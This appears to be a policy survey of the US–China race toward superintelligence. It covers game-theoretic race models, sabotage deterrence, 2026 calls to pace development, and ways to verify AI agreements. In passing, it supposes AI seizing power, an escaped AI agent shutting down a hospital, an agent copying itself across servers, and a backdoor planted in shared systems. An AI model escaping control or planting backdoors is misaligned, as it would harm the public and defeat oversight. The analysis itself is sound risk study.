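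A large enough prize makes racing worthwhile even when the danger is high. If winning were worth 30 instead of 10, racing would be the better choice in all three rows, including the one with a 45 per cent chance of disaster. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects superintelligence to bring a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Losing to a state with that advantage might also be much worse than getting nothing. If defeat were worth −10 instead of 0, a state in the third row would do better to race if its rival did, because it would lose 9 on average by racing and 12 by holding back.

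The case for racing is strongest when a rival will race whatever anyone else does. Most of the danger then exists already, so a state that stays out avoids little of it and gives up any chance of winning. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race in that situation. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

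Whether a rival would cheat depends partly on how dangerous it thinks racing is. A government that puts the danger, q, at 20 per cent would gain nothing by breaking an agreement on mutual restraint, even if it cared little about keeping its word. Advocates of racing who expect China to cheat therefore assume either that Beijing thinks the danger is small or that it values winning very highly.

Some advocates think that racing can make AI safer. Researchers can better study the dangers of powerful systems once they have them, and the systems may later help with the research. Aschenbrenner also wanted America to use part of its lead to work on safety and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

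In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung object that this plan needs several things to go right. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms or overthrow the Chinese government with bearable losses. It would also have to want a safety regime, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. This last objection is slightly too strong, since the White House's AI plan proposes research on controlling AI, but that document contains no promise to use any of the American lead to proceed more cautiously.

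### How a race wears down safety

The example treats the danger of racing as a fixed number. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a model in which the danger comes from the choices of competing "teams", which could be companies or countries. Much of the later work starts from this model.

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ (mu). Each chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster, so the chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

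Suppose that one team has a capability of 1.0 and a safety level of 0.9, while a weaker rival has a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.2. If a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, the weaker team wins by 0.4 to 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. The stronger team can win by cutting its safety level to just under 0.6, which halves the danger to about 40 per cent. This is the argument for racing to keep power from a more reckless rival. But the weaker team can respond by dropping its remaining precautions. The stronger team then has to cut its safety level to below 0.4 to win, which raises the danger to about 60 per cent.

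How far teams go depends on enmity, written e. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each has a 1/n chance of winning when all choose the same safety level. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ. The loss is ε/n, from the extra danger in cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en), and every team chooses that level, up to a maximum of 1.

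Teams are therefore less careful when they dislike one another more, when there are more of them, or when they differ little in skill (a small μ). When skills are similar, a team that skimps on safety can easily overtake the others.

Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses safety of x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams take the greatest risks. If all capabilities are public, the best team wins and sets its safety at its lead over the second-best team divided by e. At full enmity, that is as careful as it can be while still beating a runner-up that takes no precautions at all. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

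| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' strength. Such a team takes on the added risk of each safety cut even in races it would have won anyway, which discourages cutting. A team that knows a rival is close behind can tell that a cut will affect its chance of winning. When enmity and μ are both low, public knowledge of every team's strength is safer than each team knowing only its own, so public knowledge is not always the most dangerous case.

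If this holds for states, intelligence agencies that report a rival closing the gap may be making both countries less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support. Participants who were behind in the race were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and participants also reacted to their opponents' earlier choices. But the players were risking their standing in a game, and a head of government might be more careful when a country is at stake.

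Other models suggest that openness helps when competitors are trying to slow down together. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. In Gan's own model, requiring AI companies to publish their findings immediately slows them all to the pace they would choose jointly, since none of them can get ahead. The two kinds of openness differ, because seeing a rival's progress does not give a company the rival's findings. Secrecy may make an uncontrolled race safer while also making an agreed slowdown harder to keep.

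The 2013 model leaves out possibilities that matter to states. Its teams cannot make agreements, and they never regard a disaster as worse than a hated rival's victory. A government that expected a disaster to kill its own population would be more careful than these teams. Armstrong and colleagues do recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging projects to make AI safer.

### What the winner would gain

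In *Against racing to AGI*, the race view rests on four assumptions: that building AGI soon is feasible, that controlling it alone gives a decisive strategic advantage, that national security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some other state is racing or will race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this view as a prisoner's dilemma in a decision table, then change the payoffs step by step as they argue against it.

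| Step | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | The race view |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Racing brings more catastrophic risks |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | The winner may not get a decisive advantage |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Cooperation lowers risks and brings benefits |

The first change rests on a list of five possible catastrophes: AI with the wrong goals seizing power, people misusing AI that obeys them, preventive war, a build-up of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual handover of decisions to machines. Technical research to make AI do what its designers intend would directly remove only the first. A state could win the race, keep control of its AI and still face the others.

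Racing also shortens the time available for safety work. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next, and legislatures cannot write laws twice as fast. Safety tests also lose much of their value if a state has decided in advance not to stop when a system fails one.

These dangers make a two-sided race worse, but at step 2 the table is still a prisoner's dilemma, so each state does better by racing, whatever the other does.

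The doubts about a decisive advantage matter more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that dominance may require a very large lead, such as being at capability level 30 when the rival is at level 15, whereas advocates of racing often imagine that the first state to cross a threshold will dominate. Large leads are hard to keep because AI companies cannot yet stop the best-equipped state spies from stealing their models, and a state that feared domination might sabotage the leader's data centres.

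The best objection to this is that AI which improves AI could turn a lead of months into an enormous one. They answer that such an intelligence explosion would also make everyone, including the leader, more likely to lose control. That is a good reason to fear an explosion, but a weaker reason to think that no state could win one, and the chance of winning tempts states to race.

At step 3 racing alone is worth no more than mutual restraint, and only the last step produces a stag hunt. Any figure above 3 for mutual restraint would also produce one, since the numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes. But the payoff of 5 assumes that the two states also cooperate in ways that make AI safer and war less likely. Two states that held back while distrusting each other would get less. The conclusion that racing serves nobody therefore depends heavily on how well such cooperation would work.

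### Why the prize could provoke a war

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing is self-defeating on its advocates' own assumptions. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their survival first. To be decisive, the advantage would have to come suddenly, before others could catch up, and be large enough to overcome a rival's nuclear weapons.

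If these assumptions are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It would have reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of avoiding nuclear war. The United States could escape this danger only if China didn't know what superintelligence means, didn't know about the project, or believed it could win the race itself. The first contradicts the assumptions, and the second is unlikely with a project of this size. The third requires a close race, which the United States might lose.

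A state that gets past this point must then keep control of a system that is, by assumption, stronger than the armed forces of a great power. If it succeeds, whoever controls the system could have enough power at home to end the democracy the project was supposed to protect.

The argument damages Aschenbrenner's case, because the more decisive the prize, the more reason a rival has to fight over it. It does much less damage to the case for American leadership in AI for the sake of trade or ordinary military strength, and Katzke and Futerman say that seeking a general technological advantage need not involve racing to superintelligence. They call the situation a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. They believe states could check that others were keeping an agreement, because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That seems doubtful, because the companies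 most likely to build such a system sell their best models to ordinary customers.

It is also uncertain whether a race would lead to war. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why a state might not attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them risking nuclear war over activity that looks harmless. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government that could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself might do the same. AI capabilities are also harder to measure than missile stockpiles, so two governments could each think they were stronger and expect to win a war.

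The paper adds two dangers to that of war. A state might race and lose, since at most one can win, and humanity might lose control of AI altogether. The paper also explains why a government might race against its own interests. It quotes a warning that officials who think defeat unbearable could accept a double-digit risk of losing control, as some people in the Cold War said they would be "Better dead than Red". Such officials see losing as extremely bad, and in the example that is one of the changes that make racing look right.

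Leonard Dung co-wrote *Against racing to AGI*, the paper on the triple risk, and a third paper on whether states could agree to stop, so these papers are not independent of one another.

### When a pause would pay

The third paper, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), answers the common objection that a moratorium on superintelligence is hopeless because every state gains by continuing. It models two states that each choose to race or pause. In its model, racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe and pausing carries none, but a state that pauses is slower and more likely to lose.

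The outcome depends on four variables. One is how far ahead the leader is. Another, W, is the size of the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. C is the cost of losing control of AI, measured against a safe win worth 1, and σ (sigma) is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × L − 1,

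where L is the chance that it would lose if both states did the same thing, and e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. A similar formula gives the higher cost at which a state should pause even while its rival races. For two evenly matched states, L is one half and the formulas give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
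|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

In the first row, two states will race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Roussel and colleagues call this world "Preemption". Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt ("Trust"), and above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does ("Safe Harmony"). Greater uncertainty and a smaller prize both make a pause easier to sustain.

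States that are not evenly matched can end up in a fourth world, "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the state behind races. This happens at costs from about 1.4 to 3.6 if σ is 0.1 and the leader is far enough ahead to win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice. The leader already expects to win, so it has little to gain from taking risks. The state behind races because it has its best chance to overtake when the leader is cautious.

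Where C falls relative to these thresholds depends heavily on what people mean by losing control. Someone who expects it to cause human extinction will put C far above 8.9, where racing makes no sense even if the rival races. An official who pictures an expensive accident that engineers eventually fix may put C below 1.6.

The 15 per cent is also a judgement, drawn from surveys in which AI researchers estimated the danger of advanced AI in general. If it were 5 per cent, the first threshold in the top row would rise from 1.6 to 2.9. The model also treats each country as one decision-maker that chooses once, and assumes that both see the same level of danger. In practice, disagreement about the danger is probably one of the main obstacles to an agreement.

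Roussel and colleagues admit that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited", but they think it is growing because people are becoming more worried. They cite a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, the founding of government AI safety institutes, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump has since cancelled. The poll comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban and employs two of the paper's seven authors. Public worry has probably grown, but American policy has not consistently followed it.

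### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

A state that will not race and does not trust its rival to hold back could threaten to sabotage the rival's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (*Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025) call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war. Schmidt and Wang had earlier helped spread the idea of an AI race.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a bid for AI dominance endangers every other state, because a state that succeeds could dominate the others and one that fails could lose control of its AI. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project, starting with covert sabotage of model training and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. If every government expects this, none will make the attempt. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

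The threat of sabotage could deter a state from racing even if sabotage were not certain. In the first row of the example, a state gets 8.5 by racing alone and 6 by holding back with its rival. If sabotage would leave the racer with nothing, a 30 per cent chance of it would reduce the value of racing alone to 5.95, slightly less than the value of mutual restraint. The threat could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which mutual restraint holds, without either state changing its mind about the danger of AI.

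Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep the arrangement stable by making clear how they would respond at each stage, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see more of what happens inside the centres. They also want states to keep advanced chips and models from terrorists. They accept competition, and recommend that states make their own chips and adopt AI in their armed forces.

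The difficulties with deterrence are mostly about escalation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* that AI projects may become very hard to hack, partly because AI can find and fix weaknesses in their defences. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, missiles would be the only threat left. A state could also fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model there. Better algorithms will eventually let developers train powerful systems without giant data centres, so deterrence would only delay progress.

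States have considered this kind of attack before. In the early 1960s the United States thought seriously about crippling China's nuclear programme but did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A government that let a rival acquire nuclear weapons may not attack a data centre because of what a model might become. The threat is even less believable if the same data centres are used both for ordinary commercial models and for a bid for dominance, since there is no agreed line between the two.

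Sabotage would also undermine the alert system that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026, which relies on each side believing that a strange failure could be an accident. If the two governments were secretly sabotaging each other's training runs, neither would have much reason to believe that.

*Against racing to AGI* leaves open whether deterrence is worth the danger. A race may also make war more likely, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some promise in using deterrence to gain time while governments work out how to cooperate. The threat would have to frighten a rival enough to slow it without making it unwilling to talk.

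### The calls to pace development

In September 2026, some of the people who build the most capable AI systems called for a slower race. In an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Days earlier, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV.

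The companies needed governments for the other two steps. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to a competitor, and Gan finds that this achieves much less than a rule that binds every company, because its rivals slow down only partly. In Gan's calculations, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts. A common rule would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 4. These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range.

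Trump rejected the calls within two days. Axios's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026) gives his answer in its title. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also quotes him as saying that the United States was "leading China, and all others". Other company leaders had given him reason to think the industry was divided. In August, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called for measures to speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals".

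At the end of the month Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties or limit on speed, and predicts that it will not slow the race because each company would still gain as much as before by going faster. Audits could still make each step safer. But even if every company had to put a quarter of its computing power into safety research, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario would fall only to about 54 per cent.

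Washington's refusal is surprising if the models are right that the leader is best placed to be cautious. It makes sense if Trump thinks the danger is small and the prize is large, and his public statements fit both beliefs. Someone with those beliefs is in the first row of the example, where promising to hold back means giving up 2.5.

Beijing did not agree to slow down either. It accepted that AI was dangerous and referred the matter to the UN. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the trailing state must fear disaster more than the leader does before it will pause, because if both pause at the same time, the trailing state is more likely to lose.

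Trump's answer also made it harder for Beijing to choose restraint, even if Chinese leaders privately fear superintelligence. If they see the situation as a stag hunt and believe him that America will keep going, their best response is to keep going too.

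## Can rivals check each other's promises and share safety research?

A state willing to hold back if its rival does the same needs a way to tell what the rival is doing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led by researchers at the Oxford Martin School, argues that better checks can turn a deadlock into a workable agreement. It cites the 1987 treaty on American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, which became possible after new ways of verifying missiles appeared.

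A government that opens its data centres to prove it has kept a promise may also reveal unrelated secrets. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, therefore sort methods by how much they require of the suspected country. Some, such as satellite photography, need little or no access to the country. Others, such as inspections, need its permission, and a third group needs rules on advanced hardware.

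Diplomats and researchers have proposed promises to report serious AI incidents, to keep humans in command of weapons, and to limit the training of powerful models. Each promise requires more of a state than the one before. Reporting an incident takes little sacrifice, requiring human approval can slow an army in battle, and a country that limits training could lose its lead. The promises rank differently by how hard they are to check, according to estimates by Harack and colleagues.

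| Agreement | Could states verify it today? | After five years of serious work? |
|---|---|---|
| Detect AI emergencies and respond to them | No | Maybe |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |

A limit on training requires the largest concession from a state but is the most likely to be verifiable. States may find rules on weapons easier to accept partly because a state that broke them would probably not be caught.

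### Reporting incidents

A government can see an incident that reaches its own networks even if the other government doesn't report it. If an escaped American AI agent shuts down a hospital in Chengdu and no alert arrives through the channel agreed in September 2026, Beijing will know that Washington either broke its promise or knew nothing about the agent.

An incident that stays inside the country where it began is much harder for other states to detect. Harack and colleagues warn against relying on states to report even very important events, and note that the Soviet Union tried to keep the 1986 meltdown at Chernobyl secret. It failed because the wind carried radiation to Sweden, where workers at another nuclear plant detected it. An AI agent that copies itself around its developer's servers releases nothing that a neighbouring country could measure. A year without alerts might therefore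 mean either that there were no serious incidents or that officials kept quiet about them.

A shared definition of an incident would reduce that doubt. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) suggests that governments work on one together, along with standards for what a report should contain and who should receive it. A government could then compare the alerts it received with the incidents that journalists, companies and whistleblowers later made public, and if even one serious incident was missing from the alerts, it would have reason to doubt the rest.

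Checking that a rival has reported everything would require constant monitoring of what its computers run, which is as intrusive as checking its training. Some emergency plans would also let states shut down a dangerous system together. Harack and colleagues point out that an adversary could use the shutdown mechanism to win a war or damage a competitor's industry. But if a few states could veto its use, it might rarely work.

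### Keeping humans in command of weapons

An outside observer who sees a missile destroy a truck can't tell how the decision to fire was made. The main evidence of human approval is a log entry, which the army itself keeps and which software can write. Even an accurate log might show only that an officer pressed a button four seconds after a prompt appeared, not whether she had thought about the target.

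Harack and colleagues consider several ways for a state to prove that its weapons obey limits. It could show an inspector the hardware to demonstrate that the AI has no access to the firing mechanism. The inspector would have to check every weapon of that type in some way, and would learn a great deal that is irrelevant to the promise. Engineers could also change the hardware after the visit. Or they could leave it alone and have an automated command system send the firing signal that a human is supposed to send. The weapon would look the same to the inspector, but it would have to stay in radio contact, which an enemy can jam.

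A state could instead prove that a weapon lacks the computing power, memory or electricity to act fully on its own. A software update cannot change the hardware, so this proof would last longer. But it covers only weapons too simple to be the main worry, and more efficient software may eventually let a small chip do what once needed a large one.

It might also show that the AI model inside a weapon has passed agreed tests. But software is easy to replace. A missile will be the same the day after inspectors count it, whereas an army could send a new model to ten thousand drones overnight.

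War can provide some evidence that a government has broken its promise. If a drone keeps choosing new targets after jamming has cut its radio link, nobody is approving each one. Soldiers can also examine captured weapons. But this evidence comes only after the promise has been broken, and the government could deny breaking it by saying that a commander approved the whole operation in advance.

Any rule about how people use AI faces some of these difficulties, even in a civilian data centre. The same request to find a software flaw can come from a company testing its own network or from a criminal planning to break in. A verifier would have to know who was asking and why, which would mean seeing very private information.

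The verifier also has too much to check. Harack and colleagues suggest that the operator make a record of all its exchanges that it can't alter later, and that the verifier test a random sample. If the verifier tested one exchange in every thousand and never misjudged one, it would catch a state that made 5,000 forbidden requests more than 99 per cent of the time, but a state that made ten only about 1 per cent of the time. A few requests could be enough to help someone make a biological weapon.

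These obstacles help explain why "Pathways to Action", the 2026 REAIM document, leaves each army to judge its own compliance. Such documents may still improve how an army trains and tests, but its rivals have little way to find out whether they have.

### Limiting the training of powerful models

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes checking that chips are not being used for very large training runs. Scher and Thiergart would prefer to ban dangerous AI directly, but they think nobody yet understands the dangers well enough, so they use very large training runs as a stand-in. Their first step is to exclude computers too small for such a run, so that the checks don't burden people with personal computers.

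How easily rivals can check a limit on AI training depends on where governments set it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which cap the computing used in training, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, so 1,000 of them could reach the lowest limit in about 12 days. They would need more than 30 years to reach the highest, and even 100,000 chips would need nearly four months. A state could therefore break the lowest limit in a modest building, but would need an enormous data centre to break the highest at a single site.

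Tracking would begin at the chip factories, because very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC produces almost all of them, three companies make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Under Koopmanschap and Barten's plan, any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop production. China would therefore have to let foreign inspectors track chips through its factories while Washington restricts the machines those factories use. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, not how likely Beijing would be to agree.

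Tracking new chips doesn't account for chips that companies have already sold. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs rows of cooling towers. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so rows of them beside a small building stand out. Smaller sites are harder to identify, because the coolers for 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or a supermarket, and a site with 100 chips fits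 inside a 12-metre shipping container. One automated system for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four sites below that level.

Koopmanschap and Barten therefore estimate that detection becomes much harder below roughly 10,000 H100s. They acknowledge that this figure rests on one public study and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also assume that nobody is hiding the site, and can't rule out secret data centres of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if somebody is.

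Electricity records would help confirm that a suspected site is a data centre, because a data centre's demand stays nearly constant while most offices use far less power at night. But aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have steady demand, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. An investigator would also need help from the local power company, which might have no record of a site with its own generators.

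Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are doing. Harack and colleagues describe a system built on the developer's own records. Before training, the developer records the data, algorithms and settings it will use. During training, it saves copies of the unfinished model. For each of these records, it gives the verifier a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from the record that does not reveal its contents. If the developer later altered its records, they would no longer match the strings.

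The developer then takes the records to a neutral data centre that both countries have helped build and guard. The verifier picks part of the training run, such as the steps between two saved copies of the model, and repeats it. If the result matches the next saved copy, apart from small differences caused by the hardware, the developer very probably trained the model as it claimed. The verifier learns very little beyond whether the developer followed the rules.

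Much of the checking can be automated, but people may have to settle doubtful cases, and they will remember what they see. Harack and colleagues suggest that inspectors who see sensitive records might agree not to work for any government or major AI company for some years. Their most extreme option is for inspectors to live and work at a sealed site for years, which they think would rarely be workable.

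| Check | What it can observe | What it misses | State of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | New chips on their way to data centres | Chips sold earlier or smuggled; gaming chips | Export licences and public estimates exist, but no international register |
| Satellites | Cooling equipment at sites above about 10 megawatts | Small or disguised sites | In use |
| Power records | Large, constant demand for electricity | Sites that resemble factories or make their own power | Power companies hold the records, but foreign governments would need their cooperation |
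| Devices on chips and networks | What the chips at a known site are running | Chips at unknown sites | Some chips have useful features; new network devices need development |
| Training records | How a developer trained a declared model | Secret models and small later changes | Researchers have proposed methods, but nobody has used them to enforce a treaty |

Some Nvidia chips already support confidential computing, which lets two parties run a calculation on data that each keeps hidden from the other. Harack and colleagues think engineers could develop and install network devices in as little as several months of focused work, whereas new features on the chips would take several years. They expect rules on data centres could be verifiable within a few years if governments make a serious effort, but no government has yet announced one.

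Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centres hidden from inspectors are the problem most likely to defeat verification, and that this problem will get worse. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a dangerous model, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit, while faster chips would let a forbidden training run fit into a smaller building. Harack and colleagues also assume that developers will learn to train one model across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. If they're right, looking for large buildings will not be enough even under a high limit.

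Imperfect checks can still be useful, because a state tempted to cheat has to consider how likely it is to be caught and what would happen next. Koopmanschap and Barten leave it to others to work out how to respond to a violation, and without a credible response even excellent detection would deter nobody. Agreeing early also makes inspection easier, because once every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors only have to search for the old ones.

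### Which safety research rivals can share

Both sides would have to trust the devices that check their data centres, so American and Chinese engineers might have to design them together. Whether they should depends on what else they would learn. Some safety research also makes AI more capable. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it both less harmful and more useful.

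Bucknall and colleagues list four dangers in joint research between rivals. Such research could advance powerful AI everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, such as by planting a backdoor in a shared system. They rate four areas of safety research against these dangers.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Reveals secrets | Allows harmful acts |
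|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations of models | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

They judge that protocols and verification methods are easier for rivals to share than evaluations and infrastructure. Protocols, such as standards for reporting incidents and protecting models from theft, look safest because writing them mostly means organising common knowledge. The main risk is that a government may push for standards that favour its own companies.

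Rivals can work together on verification methods fairly safely because these methods check claims that one side has already made. An engineer can learn to measure how much computing a training run used without learning how to build a better model. But inspectors may notice how a data centre protects itself, and a government could hide a flaw in a jointly built device and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues recommend developing the devices in the open and paying people who find flaws. Five of the paper's authors also worked on the Oxford Martin report, so some of the people recommending joint work on verification specialise in it.

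Evaluating what a model can do often requires finding out how to get its best performance. Researchers discovered that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. A government that shared a trick like that to help test a rival's model would also help the rival improve the model. Tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons can also reveal specialist knowledge. Rivals can more safely work together to test whether a model gives false or biased answers, especially in several languages.

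Shared infrastructure ranges from software for running tests, which is fairly harmless, to a joint computing centre. Researchers could study safety there, but one partner might also use the centre to train a model for its army. Sharing the machines would at least make that easier to notice.

Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent plans for the US–China dialogue to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This could be safer if officials share a protocol that describes when a company should test and who should see the results, but exchanging the tests themselves would move into the area that Bucknall and colleagues consider riskier.

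### The lock on the bomb

In the early 1960s, the United States shared a nuclear safety idea with its main enemy, the Soviet Union. American nuclear weapons were stationed with allied forces in Europe, and officials worried that someone might use one without the president's permission. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered that these weapons be fitted with permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone without the code from setting off the weapon. That December, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, discussed the locks in a public speech that Soviet officials could study.

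Bucknall and colleagues say that the United States was able to share the basic designs of its early weapon locks with the Soviet Union for two reasons. Both countries saw a clear benefit in preventing an accidental war, and the locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. The United States also risked little by sharing the designs, since a lock does not make a bomb more powerful.

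The Americans also didn't need to verify anything. They could not inspect Soviet bombs for locks, but Soviet leaders had their own reasons to stop a rebellious officer from starting a war. A government can share safety knowledge usefully without a treaty if the recipient would want to apply it anyway. A method for stopping AI agents from escaping their test environment might meet that condition today, since no government wants to lose control of its own systems.

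The comparison with AI is weaker in other ways. Engineers in 1962 knew how to make a lock that worked, but nobody yet knows how to make an advanced AI system reliably obey its operators. Many methods for controlling a model also make it more useful, so sharing them is closer to sharing part of a bomb's design than sharing a lock. Governments controlled nuclear weapons, but private companies build the leading AI models, and anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards.

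The two sides may also disagree about the danger, and a safety measure is useful only to a government that believes in the risk it guards against. Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that, according to four people who attended the Geneva talks in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical. Xi has since called publicly for preventing a loss of control.

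### Do talks leak knowledge or lull one side?

Sceptics in Washington worry that safety talks teach China things it can use to catch up. They can point to Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, which opened in 1998 and trained many people who later worked elsewhere in Chinese AI. In 2015, its researchers introduced a way of building much deeper neural networks that became important to AI everywhere. Bucknall and colleagues say American joint ventures gave China's technology industry a significant boost.

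That is a good reason to choose subjects carefully, but it applies less to safety talks. The Beijing laboratory was doing research to improve AI, and its researchers published the 2015 method for everyone, including American companies. A meeting to define an AI incident would involve far less useful knowledge. Refusing official talks would also not stop knowledge from moving between the two countries, because their scientists are already in contact. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than with those in any other foreign country.

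The fear that talks will lull one side is more serious. A government might accept a promise and cut its own spending while its rival carries on in secret. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret programme for nearly two decades. The United States had already given up its offensive programme. A president who trusted an unchecked promise to stop training powerful models could make the same mistake with worse results.

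Chinese officials are similarly suspicious. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that they "naturally" regard American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap". To them, a limit on training looks like a way for the leading country to keep its lead, and American inspectors look like spies. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta, who runs an AI centre in Washington, said there was almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI.

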